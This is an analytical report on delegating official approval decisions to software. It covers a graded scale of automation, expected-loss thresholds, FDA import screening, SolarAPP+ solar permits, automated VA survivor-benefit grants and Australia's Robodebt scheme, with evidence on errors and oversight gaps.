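# Delegating approval decisions to AI systems: existing practice, evidence and the checks required

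## What does it mean to let a machine make an approval decision?

An approval decision is an official act that permits something otherwise forbidden or withheld. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator clears it, a builder may not start work without a permit, and an unemployed person receives no benefit until an official accepts the claim. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946, National Archives text), which governs US federal agencies, defines a licence broadly, as any permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". Its definition of licensing covers suspending and withdrawing a licence as well as first granting it. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023), a study of Danish officials, describes such acts more generally as legally binding decisions that settle what is lawful for a specific person or firm in a specific case.

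Safety approvals concern a drug, a medical device, a reactor, a building or a shipment of food. The evidence is mostly technical, and a mistaken approval can injure people other than the applicant. Adjudication of personal claims decides whether one person is entitled to something, such as a disability benefit or release on bail before trial. A mistaken denial harms the claimant, who often has little money or time to contest it.

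The two families overlap in difficulty. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) groups benefit claims with licences and permits, as high-volume work in which officials match facts to fairly definite criteria. It groups drug approvals with air-quality standards, because they need a synthesis of science, economics and policy. So deciding on a townhouse permit, although it is a safety approval, is more like deciding a benefit claim than approving a new cancer drug.

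### Five degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded automation at least since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats that scale as the start of the tradition. *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Roehl, 2022) distinguishes six ways of dividing authority between officials and software. Five degrees of automation are enough for approvals, and a townhouse application in Seattle can pass through all of them. City staff first check that the documents are complete (intake screening) and then that the design meets the codes (plan review).

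1. Sorting the queue. Software determines which application an official opens first, or which ones get a close look. An official decides every case.
2. Drafting the analysis. Software extracts measurements from the plans, compares them with the code and writes up the result. The reviewer uses the draft and reaches a conclusion independently.
3. Recommending, with human sign-off. Software proposes issuing the permit or sending the plans back, and the proposal takes effect only when an official confirms it.
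4. Granting alone, or grant-only automation. Software issues the permit if every check passes and hands every other application to a person. No applicant receives a refusal from a machine.
5. Deciding both ways. Software issues permits and refuses them, and an official opens the file only if the applicant objects.

Grant-only automation is the stage at which an approval becomes binding, meaning here that it takes legal effect without a person deciding the individual case. In practice this may happen sooner, because a reviewer who confirms every recommendation unread has delegated the decision, even if the reviewer is still formally responsible for it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades AI systems by the role left to their user, lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem. Sorting the queue also gives a system some influence, since an application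 at the bottom waits longer and one marked low-risk may get a less thorough review.

The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* covers a 2025 trial of an AI tool meant to help applicants find errors before they submit. CivCheck had no authority over any permit, but its mistakes help show what higher degrees of delegation would involve. At intake it flagged 4 of 29 applications for lacking a land survey that staff had chosen to excuse. One site had steep slopes, which normally require the survey, but the work was entirely inside an existing basement, so staff consulted the geotechnical team and waived it. Under grant-only automation, those four applications would go to a person, who could waive the survey, but a machine that could also refuse applications would have sent them back.

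Automation that can only grant applications does not prevent wrong approvals. In plan review, staff compared CivCheck's results with their own on 1,262 checks across 57 applications. In 6.4% of the checks (about 81), the tool indicated a pass where reviewers required a correction, and in 1.9% it flagged something that reviewers approved. Each application had about 22 checks, so the share of permits wrongly issued could be much higher than 6.4%. It could also be lower, if other failed checks stopped the same applications. Seattle recommended going further only with voluntary screening for completeness, followed by the normal review. Toronto offers applicants a similar tool, but its staff still "make all final decisions", according to the city's *Building Permit Application Pre-Check* page.

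A machine that issues permits by itself also needs people to answer for its decisions and handle challenges to them. Accountability means that an identified person or body must explain a decision and bear consequences for it. Caputo argues that accountability depends on outsiders being able to find out the reasons for the decision and who was responsible for it. Contestability means that affected people can learn the reasons, dispute the decision and have it changed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes a common legal form of contestability, the right to ask a person to inspect an automated decision and consider changing it.

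Override is the power to reverse one machine decision, suspend a class of them or withdraw approvals already given. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives a simple example in which a model classes a patient as ineligible for emergency care, and a nurse who knows the patient's history reverses the decision. Withdrawing an approval is harder because a faulty product may be in thousands of homes before anyone notices the error.

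### Rule engines, risk scores and language models

A rule engine applies conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, a check passes if the application includes a site plan and the building is below the height limit. The same facts always give the same result, and an inspector can read the conditions and test borderline cases before anyone uses them. Errors can arise when people translate the law into conditions or enter the facts. Seattle's staff sometimes found it hard to define which projects required which documents, even for small houses. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) proposes a way around this difficulty for decisions such as the allocation of school places in Spain. The software verifies the fixed conditions, then sets out the legally available options, with reasons, where the responsible body has discretion.

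A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a case is to turn out badly. In a simple version, statisticians use past cases with known outcomes to fit a weight to each feature, such as a firm's earlier violations. The software adds up the weights for a new case and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can read the weights, but to find out whether the score is accurate, the agency has to run it on cases it was not fitted to and count the errors. That count is a guide to future accuracy only while new cases resemble past ones. Larger learned models (software whose behaviour comes from training on data) have too many weights to read, so the agency has to rely mostly on testing.

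A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given an application and an instruction, it can write a memo that ends in a recommendation. It can handle material that no one has sorted into fields, such as an engineer's letter or a trial report. But it contains no list of approval conditions, so an agency cannot check it condition by condition as it can a rule engine. Its output can change with the wording of the input or with the randomness used to generate text, and the reasons in the memo may not match the computation that produced the recommendation. The agency can and should test the model on thousands of sample cases before using it.

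Real systems mix these techniques. CivCheck uses AI to turn plans into structured data and then runs fixed rules on the data. The user can see the logic of each check, but a correct rule can still give a wrong answer if the AI misreads a drawing. Roehl interviewed 43 people in Danish public administration and found that most of the risks and opportunities they raised depended on the degree of automation rather than the technique. But Roehl submitted the article in January 2022, before language models were in general use. These models are difficult to inspect in advance, which may well weaken the finding.

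### Two errors and a threshold

An agency makes a false approval when it permits something it should have refused, and a false refusal when it refuses something it should have permitted. For drugs, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) describes these errors as approving an ineffective therapy and rejecting an effective one, and notes that a regulator can eliminate false approvals by rejecting every drug. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

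How sure should a regulator be before saying yes? Let $p$ be the probability that a product is unsafe, $L_A$ the loss from a false approval and $L_R$ the loss from a false refusal, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Approval goes wrong only if the product is unsafe, so its expected loss is $pL_A$. Refusal goes wrong only if the product is safe, so its expected loss is $(1-p)L_R$. The general principle, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for predictions of all kinds, is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Approval is then right only if

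$$pL_A < (1-p)L_R.$$

Adding $pL_R$ to both sides gives $p(L_A+L_R) < L_R$, and therefore

$$p < \frac{L_R}{L_A+L_R}.$$

If a false approval causes 99 times as much loss as a false refusal, the threshold is 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. A product with a 2% chance of being unsafe then fails the test, even though it is very probably safe, because approving it has an expected loss of 1.98 in units of $L_R$ and refusing it 0.98. If a false approval causes only nine times as much loss, the threshold is 10% and the same product passes.

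All this assumes that $p$ is calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred products given a 1% risk is unsafe. Grant-only automation also changes the threshold, because products the machine doesn't approve go to a person for review instead of being refused. If a review costs $c$ and the reviewer is always right, the machine should approve only when $pL_A < c$. With the 99-to-1 ratio and a review that costs a tenth as much as a false refusal, the threshold drops from 1% to about 0.1%. Real reviewers make mistakes, which raises the threshold somewhat.

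The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of losses that a threshold implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Software that approves whenever "safe" is likelier than "unsafe" has a threshold of 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad, whether or not anyone chose that. Elkan advises estimating the probability first and then applying the losses explicitly. When a language model returns only "approve", the ratio isn't visible.

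The ratio is a value judgment, so no amount of predictive accuracy can determine it. Philosophers of science have argued since at least 1953 about who should make such judgments. That year, Richard Rudner argued that evidence never removes all chance of error, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must weigh how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Objectivity*). Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can limit themselves to assessing how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, without deciding whether to accept it.

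A regulator has to say yes or no, but Jeffrey's reply suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the machine estimates $p$ and an accountable body sets the losses. The division will not be perfectly clean, because values also enter earlier. Heather Douglas gives the example of experts who disagree about whether rat tissue is benign or cancerous but must class it as one or the other. A model trained on their labels will reflect those choices.

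Reasonable people can disagree widely about the ratio, as drug regulation shows. Trial designers customarily cap the chance of passing an ineffective drug at 2.5%, which is an error rate among ineffective drugs and so a different quantity from $p$. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls the customary limits arbitrary and objects that they ignore the relative costs of the errors. Montazerhodjat and Lo based the costs on the burden of each disease and found that the best cap was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that rejecting an effective drug is typically worse for society than approving an ineffective one, the reverse of the 99-to-1 case. The right ratio depends largely on what a false approval lets through,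 since a badly designed reactor can do far more harm than a useless pill, which wastes money and time.

### Why the question is pressing

The volume of decisions is large. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) examined the potential of AI to help automate 143 million UK government transactions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took on the regulation of tobacco and gained wider powers over cosmetics between 2008 and 2024. Later in that period, staffing problems meant it could not complete as many drug inspections as before, according to GAO's *FDA* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office.

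Since then the agency has shrunk. A letter from the Democratic congressman Frank Pallone (2026) cites health department figures showing 4,550 fewer staff as of April 13, 2026, a fall of almost 22%. Pallone also cites press reports that by May the FDA had filled 350 of 3,200 planned posts for reviewers and investigators. Approvals have not so far fallen everywhere. MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads* reports that the FDA's device centre authorised 124 new devices in 2025, on par with 2024, and was on track to meet its review targets. But a lawyer quoted there described new reviewers taking over partway through an application and being more conservative, so that the threshold for approval in effect changed with the reviewer.

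Software has also become capable enough to make delegation attractive. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that advanced models can do the research, analysis and writing that make up most of governance. FDA reviewers already have AI tools, and software clears some imports and issues some solar permits without a person involved. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". An agency short of reviewers has a reason to delegate more of the work, but it also has fewer people to decide the cases a machine refers and to check the ones it approves.

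## Which safety approvals do machines already issue alone?

Two American systems grant safety approvals every day with no official deciding the individual case. One lets imported food, drugs and devices into the country, and the other approves rooftop solar installations. Utah has also begun pilots of AI prescribing, and some survivor benefits are automatic, but these two systems have run for years and there are published figures on their performance.

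### Releasing imports

The FDA must allow each imported food, medicine, cosmetic or medical device into the country. It decides separately on each line, which is one product in a shipment. According to an FDA announcement, it decided on 58 million lines in 2024 and 75 million in 2025. The 2025 total is 29% higher and averages about 200,000 lines a day.

Every import line first goes through PREDICT, a screening system the FDA has used since 2011. FDA's *Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Targeting (PREDICT)* (2014), a set of slides for importers, gives the system's purposes as keeping out goods that break the rules and speeding up the rest. The FDA wanted more automatic releases to give its reviewers more time for risky lines.

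US customs first sends the FDA the importer's declaration, which covers the product, its country of origin and the firms involved. PREDICT combines this with the FDA's own records of recalls, laboratory results, refused shipments and violations, according to the agency's 2026 privacy assessment of PREDICT. GAO's *Imported Food Safety* (2016) adds that some data come from states, foreign governments, newspapers and websites.

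PREDICT then calculates a risk score for each line using rules that staff have written. A rule can raise the score if, for example, an earlier shipment from the same manufacturer failed a laboratory test, and several rules may apply to one line. *Final Admissibility*, a poster by FDA staff and consultants (Parcover, Konduri and colleagues), explains that the system converts the raw score into a percentile and compares it with a threshold for that type of product. PREDICT recommends holding the line for an officer if the percentile is above the threshold, and otherwise recommends letting it proceed. The poster describes an officer making the final decision, but the privacy assessment says that relatively low-risk lines go through without further review. The importer receives a "May Proceed" message.

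PREDICT also looks up details such as registration numbers and marketing approvals in FDA databases. If a lookup fails, the line goes to a person, even if its score is low. FDA's *Entry Review* lists other reasons for human review, including missing information, an import alert on the product or manufacturer, and selection for routine sampling.

Since August 2025 a single national team has handled these referrals. Its reviewers can release the product, ask for documents, order an examination or ask the compliance branch to detain the goods. They can also correct faulty data and run the screening again. PREDICT itself can only release a line or refer it to a reviewer, which makes it a case of grant-only automation. The FDA can still act against a released product if a problem emerges.

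PREDICT released 26% of entries by itself in 2014 and 62% of lines in 2016, according to figures the FDA gave GAO. The increase followed a move to a new central customs system, so better data handling may have contributed more than any change in the goods. If the share were still 62%, PREDICT would have released about 46 million lines by itself in 2025 and left about 28 million for people.

Human reviewers would have only about 20 seconds for each referred line. According to the FDA's announcement, the national team saves 3,388 staff hours a month, a 20% cut, which implies that about 13,500 hours a month remain for roughly 2.4 million referred lines. Perhaps the automatic share is now well above 62%, or those hours cover only part of the work. If neither is true, much of the human review must be cursory.

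GAO found some evidence that the scores are informative. In data from 2012 to 2014, food with higher scores was more likely to be examined and to turn out to violate the rules. But the FDA physically examines only about 1% of imported food each year and concentrates on the risky lines, so a contaminated shipment with a low score would usually go unnoticed unless someone fell ill. To learn its rate of false approvals, the agency would have to examine a random sample of the lines that PREDICT releases.

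The rules are easy to inspect in principle, but they have had less testing than one might expect. Anyone at the agency with access can read them, and staff in its import compliance branch can change them. The FDA's own evaluation recommended a rule-testing system in 2013, and in 2017 the agency told GAO that it was still developing one. Parcover and colleagues, working with data from 2021, complain that it is hard to try out a rule on realistic data before using it, and that no audit procedure ensures that existing rules still work as intended.

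They also criticise the thresholds, which staff assess by hand once a year and change only when the directors of the product centres ask. It makes sense for directors to control the thresholds, since setting one is a value judgment, but an annual assessment seems slow for a system whose workload grew by 29% in one year.

In the privacy assessment for PREDICT, the FDA answered "No" to the question of whether the system uses AI tools or technologies. The agency's public page *Entry Screening Systems and Tools* says PREDICT uses "automated data mining, pattern discovery", which sounds more like machine learning. The two accounts are compatible if the data mining only supplies information to rules that people write. The page also says the FDA withholds scores from importers, brokers and the public because PREDICT is an investigative tool. Smugglers could learn from the scores, but withholding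 them may also make it hard for honest importers to find out why their goods are repeatedly held.

### Trying a learned model on the same task

Parcover and colleagues tested whether machine learning could do better than the rules. They used random forests, in which many decision trees each classify a line as acceptable or not and the majority decides. They trained separate models for cosmetics, devices and dietary supplements. To predict the outcomes for each month from May to September 2021, they trained each model on the previous 36 months of decisions.

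They measured success by the F1 score. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged lines that really are violations, and recall, $R$, is the share of violations that the system flags. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The existing tool typically scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Averaged over the three product types, the best models improved on this by 10% to 25.7%, depending on the month and the version. These gains are relative, so a 25.7% improvement would raise a score of 0.65 to about 0.82. All four versions of the model beat the rules in every month, except for cosmetics in May and June.

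This is a substantial improvement, but not necessarily in safety. The models learned to predict the final status FDA officers gave each line, so if officers routinely missed a certain kind of contamination, a model that missed it too would score well. The F1 score also weights precision and recall equally, whereas an agency might consider a false approval many times worse than a false refusal. The result shows that a learned model can imitate the agency's decisions better than the current rules do, at least for these products.

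The FDA's food programme ran a separate project that checked predictions against laboratory and sensory tests. It began with imported seafood in 2019. According to FDA (2022), a model ran at all 328 US ports of entry from February to July 2021. Within seconds of receiving an entry, it could recommend whether to take a sample, but it did not release any entries.

FDA's *Needle in a Haystack* reports results for such models as of October 2023. Of the sampled imports that a model had flagged for dangerous bacteria, 5.5% were in violation, compared with 3.4% of all samples in the comparison. For unapproved antibiotics in seafood, the figures were 11.1% and 4.4%. So the models helped the agency choose what to test, although most of the flagged goods it tested were not in violation.

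Releasing goods is harder than choosing samples. In a test on historical data, the model for decomposed seafood caught 74.3% of violations. A miss matters little when the model only suggests extra samples, because PREDICT and the officers still screen everything else. If the model cleared seafood by itself, every miss would be a false approval.

The FDA planned a trial for the project's third phase that could have shown more about what automatic release misses. Officers were to collect 2,000 seafood samples, split equally among products flagged by both PREDICT and the learned model, by PREDICT alone, by the model alone, and by neither. They would not know which group a product belonged to. The products that neither system flagged matter most for delegation, because both systems would have let through any violation among them. However, the design links that group to expert knowledge, so officers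 may have picked products they were suspicious of. A random selection would give a better estimate.

In a later version of *Needle in a Haystack*, the FDA credits the models with finding 175 samples in violation, and notes that it had never sampled 35% of the supply chains the models flagged. But it says the models are meant to "enhance (not replace)" existing targeting. People decide what to sample, and PREDICT's rules release shipments.

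### Instant permits for rooftop solar

Most American homeowners need a local permit before an installer can put solar panels on the roof. Procedures differ between cities and counties, and many have struggled to keep up with demand. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), developed SolarAPP+ to standardise permitting and launched it in July 2021. Local authorities can use it for free.

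The installer enters the solar installation's specifications into SolarAPP+, which checks them against building and electrical codes. Many of the checks are arithmetic. For example, one common rule for homes with batteries requires the home's load and electrical supply together to stay within the capacity of the busbar, the metal strip that connects the house to the grid. If the design complies, SolarAPP+ approves it immediately and generates a checklist for the inspector. In some places SolarAPP+ also issues the permit. In others the installer uploads the approved plans to the city's software, which issues the permit at once.

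Only residential systems that meet a list of conditions are eligible, and other projects go through the ordinary review. The median system is small, at 6 kilowatts. Most local authorities also require an inspection of the installed system before the owner can connect it to the grid.

Cook, Akar and colleagues (2024), in *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*, studied 18,906 projects that 668 installers submitted in 2023. The median SolarAPP+ review took zero days, compared with seven business days for ordinary permits. About 13% of ordinary permits took more than 30 business days, compared with fewer than 1% of SolarAPP+ permits. Manual review takes 25 to 60 minutes of staff time, so they estimate that local authorities saved 9,080 to 21,790 hours that year, the work of about 4 to 10 full-time employees. That saving is modest across so many authorities, and applicants probably benefit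 more from the faster approvals.

The safety results are harder to interpret. Cook and colleagues found that, across 11 jurisdictions, 35% of SolarAPP+ projects without batteries failed at least one inspection, against 29% of comparable projects with ordinary permits. Without Phoenix, the SolarAPP+ rate was lower, at 23% against 26%. The two earlier reviews, *SolarAPP+ Performance Review* (Cook, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2022) and *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2022 Data)* (Cook, Yu and colleagues, 2023), reported more favourable results.

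| Year | SolarAPP+ permits or projects | Jurisdictions with inspection data | Failure rate, SolarAPP+ | Failure rate, ordinary review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,291 | 7 | 17% | 27% |
| 2022 | 11,092 | 12 | 17% | 24% |
| 2023 | 18,906 | 11 | 35% | 29% |
| 2023, without Phoenix | – | 10 | 23% | 26% |

The years are not strictly comparable because the set of jurisdictions changed, the 2021 figures are shares of inspections rather than projects, and the 2023 figures leave out systems with batteries. Excluding Phoenix is also a judgment call. It issued more SolarAPP+ permits than anywhere else, so its results may be a better guide to heavy use than those of a small city with a few dozen permits, but its installers or inspectors could be unusual for reasons unrelated to the software.

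None of the reviews controls for differences between installers who use SolarAPP+ and those who don't. If careful installers adopt the software first, their projects will fail fewer inspections even if the software adds nothing. If instant permits attract hurried installers instead, the comparison will make the software look worse than it is. Eligibility may also matter, because unusual designs have to go through the ordinary route and may be harder to install correctly. Cook and colleagues treat the idea that SolarAPP+ reduces failures as a working hypothesis, and conclude only that it does not seem to cause problems at inspection. That seems fair for most of the places they studied, though the results from Phoenix need explaining.

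Failed inspections are also a poor measure of wrongly issued permits. In 2023, 78% of the SolarAPP+ failures with a known reason involved poor workmanship, which no review of the plans could have caught. About 13% involved rescheduling, mostly because nobody was home, and 17% involved a missing checklist or an installation that did not match the approved plan (some projects had more than one problem). The 35% therefore does not measure the software's error rate. To measure that, experienced reviewers would have to check a sample of the designs it approved without knowing its verdict.

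The system has since grown quickly. NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* reports 37,393 permits in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with 215 jurisdictions fully using the platform and 49 piloting it. Systems with batteries rose from 26% of projects in 2023 to 73% of permits in 2024. The 2023 review had records of only 156 SolarAPP+ inspections of such systems. Their failure rates were no worse than under ordinary review in the six jurisdictions with enough data, but this is little evidence for what is now the platform's main use.

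The inspections that check these automated permits may also become partly automated. In October 2025 the California Energy Commission (2025) considered a grant of almost $4 million to add AI-supported virtual inspections to SolarAPP+. AI could then examine photographs or video of the finished work.

### What made these delegations workable

SolarAPP+ checks whether a design meets a code, while PREDICT mostly estimates whether a shipment is likely to be a problem, based on the history of the product and the firms behind it. But the agencies that use them have limited the delegation in similar ways.

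The software applies standards that people wrote in advance, so it does not have to work out what "safe" means in a new situation. The electrical code specifies how much capacity a busbar needs, and FDA staff decide which facts should raise a score. When someone disagrees with a result, there is a specific rule to check, although only the FDA can see the rules behind its scores.

These systems approve only a narrow range of cases and send the rest, such as a complicated roof or an incomplete import declaration, to a person. If a system is too cautious, applicants wait longer but are not refused. But automation helps only with the share of cases that are easy. In 2023, SolarAPP+ handled about 43% of solar permits in participating places.

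Both systems approve the applicant's description, which may be wrong or dishonest. For solar, an inspector normally visits the house and compares the panels with the approved plan. For imports, physical checks are rare, so the FDA relies more on incentives. Poor or missing data raise the scores of an importer's later shipments, which makes examination more likely. That should encourage regular importers to be accurate, but it gives less reason to be accurate to a firm that plans to ship only once. For an agency approving something more dangerous, SolarAPP+ is the safer design to copy, provided the inspections continue.

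PREDICT and SolarAPP+ provide little support for letting a learned model approve a new cancer drug. No learned model makes the binding decision in PREDICT, and SolarAPP+ decides by checking a design against written codes. The FDA's learned models have imitated officers' decisions or suggested samples. When a drug arrives at the border, PREDICT checks whether it already has marketing approval, so people elsewhere have already made the hard judgment about its benefits and risks.

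A new drug also lacks the features that made delegation manageable. No code specifies how much liver damage is acceptable in exchange for two extra months of life. PREDICT can use a firm's past shipments, but a drug with a new mechanism may have few useful precedents. A solar inspector can find a loose connection in half an hour, whereas detecting a rare side effect may take years and many thousands of patients.

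Drug decisions are also too few to test a machine quickly. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a machine's approvals are wrong, an agency would need to check about 300 of them and find no errors, because $0.99^{300}$ is roughly 0.05. SolarAPP+ issues that many permits in about three days. The FDA approves roughly 50 novel drugs a year, so the same test would take six years, plus the time needed for any harm to appear. Testing on past applications would be faster, but it would provide little evidence about drugs the agency refused, since most never reached enough patients to show whether the refusal was right.

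## What went wrong when agencies automated benefit and debt decisions?

Benefit decisions are easier to audit than drug approvals, because a reviewer can reopen the file and check whether the evidence supported the payment. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) grants some survivor benefits with no human involvement. An audit published by its inspector general in April 2026 found that most of these payments were correct, but nearly all the paperwork was defective. Older systems in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands did far more damage, because governments used them to take money back from people or accuse people of fraud.

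### Survivor benefits granted without a person

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly tax-free benefit to the spouse, children or parents of a veteran whose death resulted from military service. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the VA began phasing in automatic decisions on these claims in May 2020. The software extracts data from documents such as the application and the death certificate, then applies rules written by staff in the VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service. If the claim meets every rule, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and sends the family a letter. All other claims go to staff, so the software can grant claims but cannot deny them, as with PREDICT and SolarAPP+.

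The auditors drew two samples of 80 claims each from the automatic grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. The first covered deaths that high blood pressure caused or contributed to, chosen because early tests had suggested more errors in such claims. The second covered deaths from other causes. The auditors then weighted the results to represent an estimated 8,100 grants.

The evidence supported most of the grants, but nine of the 160 sampled claims had payment errors. The inspector general's headline figures, at least 2% of grants and at least $2.7 million, are cautious lower limits. The central estimates are 418 grants, or about 5%, and $6.7 million. These estimates are rough because the sample contained so few errors, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 124 to 713 grants.

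The VA software sometimes granted a benefit for a condition unrelated to military service, failed to verify that the claimant was eligible or used the wrong start date. It also underpaid some surviving spouses who needed a caregiver. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a family who were approved for $22,692 two days after the software began processing their claim. The case involved hypertension and pulmonary hypertension, which are different conditions that only a medical opinion could have linked.

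The audit doesn't show whether staff would have made errors in fewer than 5% of the same claims, because the inspector general did not sample any claims that people had decided. VA staff make mistakes too, and Task & Purpose has reported on one employee who rubber-stamped benefits at 20 times the normal rate. Because the audit covered only grants, it also couldn't measure how often the software passed a valid claim to staff who then delayed or refused it.

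Legal defects were much more common than payment errors. None of the 160 decisions listed the evidence properly. Most mentioned only the death certificate, even though the software may have relied on other documents, for example to confirm that the claimant was the surviving spouse.

In 145 of the 160 cases, the letter also omitted the favourable findings, which are facts the VA has decided in the claimant's favour, such as that the veteran's death was connected to military service. These findings bind later VA decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. The letters had a section called "Findings of Facts", but it usually just referred the family to a general attachment about the law. The inspector general estimates that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 grants had a legal or procedural defect.

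A family that has just won its claim may not notice what the letter leaves out. But if the VA reviews the claim later, the family has no letter showing what the VA already accepted. Omitting the date the VA received a document can also hide a mistake in the start date for payments.

Other defects were trivial, such as internal code sheets that listed items in the wrong order, and staff decisions had some of the same defects. The VA's manual required a long explanation of each decision. Of the 160 automatic decisions, 159 lacked one, but claims staff often wrote short explanations too. The VA dropped the requirement in March 2025, the same month the inspector general presented the findings. The inspector general accepts that a short explanation is often enough, but points out that staff can add detail in a complicated case, while the software can't identify which cases need it.

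### A known defect and a narrow checklist

The VA could have fixed the evidence lists at the start. In April 2020, an analyst reported through the department's defect-tracking system that automatic decisions were listing only the death certificate. The Pension and Fiduciary Service closed the report the same month, reasoning that this was legally sufficient because the letter would mention the application. Auditors found the omission again in the decisions from 2023 and 2024, and similar errors in 20 decisions from September and October 2025. Unlike a careless clerk, who might leave evidence out of only some files, software repeats the omission in every file until someone changes the rule.

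Routine quality checks did not correct this, because the VA used a narrower checklist for automatic decisions. When people decide a claim, checkers look at the outcome, the summary of the evidence and how staff developed the claim. For automatic decisions, they looked mainly at whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit. Software that follows its rules will pass such a check even if those rules omit a legal requirement.

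The VA replied that the two checklists will never be identical, because the one for staff is designed to catch human inconsistency, which rule-based software doesn't have. This is a fair point and might justify checking fewer automatic decisions. It doesn't justify leaving the legal content of the letters unchecked, since that content is the same in thousands of cases and takes little work to check.

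The PACT Act of 2022 (U.S. Congress, *117th Congress Public Law 168*) required the VA to submit a plan for modernising its benefits computer systems and to describe how it would incorporate nine principles. One was that automation of claims decisions "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation", and the next was that employees should continue to make the decisions to approve claims and grant benefits. The plan that the VA submitted in 2023 and its 2024 supplement did not disclose that software was granting some claims with no human involvement.

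A week before the Act became law, the VA's lawyers had advised that its principles were aspirational, because they use "should", and would not prevent the department from paying certain survivor benefits automatically. That reading fits the text, but the VA still has a duty to describe what it intends to do, and neither document explained how automating survivor benefits would follow the principles.

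The VA agreed with only part of the recommendation to fix the decisions. It maintained that the decisions already complied with the law, arguing that no law sets a minimum number of favourable findings. It still promised improved letters by October 31, 2026, after a move to a new software platform. On July 8, 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations on the checklist and legal advice, but it still lists as open the recommendation to make the decisions and letters comply with the law.

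The VA announced in May 2025 that its staff, helped by automation, were processing more than 1,000 payments or adjustments a day for this benefit. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans supports automation but told Nieberg that the resources for checking it will have to grow with it.

### Robodebt

The Australian government ran the scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to find people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits and recover the overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual employment income from tax records and divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year. It then compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show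 that the difference was not under-reported income. If the person could not, it demanded repayment.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight (the real formulas are more complicated). A woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, correctly reports no earnings for the other 13 fortnights and receives the full A$500 for each.

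Tax records show that she earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software applies this average to each fortnight she was on benefits. At that income, her benefit would be A$450 lower each fortnight, half of the A$900 above the A$100 limit. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year. Many people on benefits don't, because their work is casual or part-time. Students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, notes an expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme, writing in Austaxpolicy. Murphy (2021) wrote in the Federal Court judgment on the first settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, that the problem should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials.

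The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It took money from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might have needed five-year-old payslips to disprove one.

In 2014, the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The royal commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

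By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating within the law, and it resumed. The anti-corruption commission later found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and it cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence for a criminal case.

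People who appealed often won. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for debts in numerous cases, but the government kept using it on everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September that aspects of the method did not comply with social security law.

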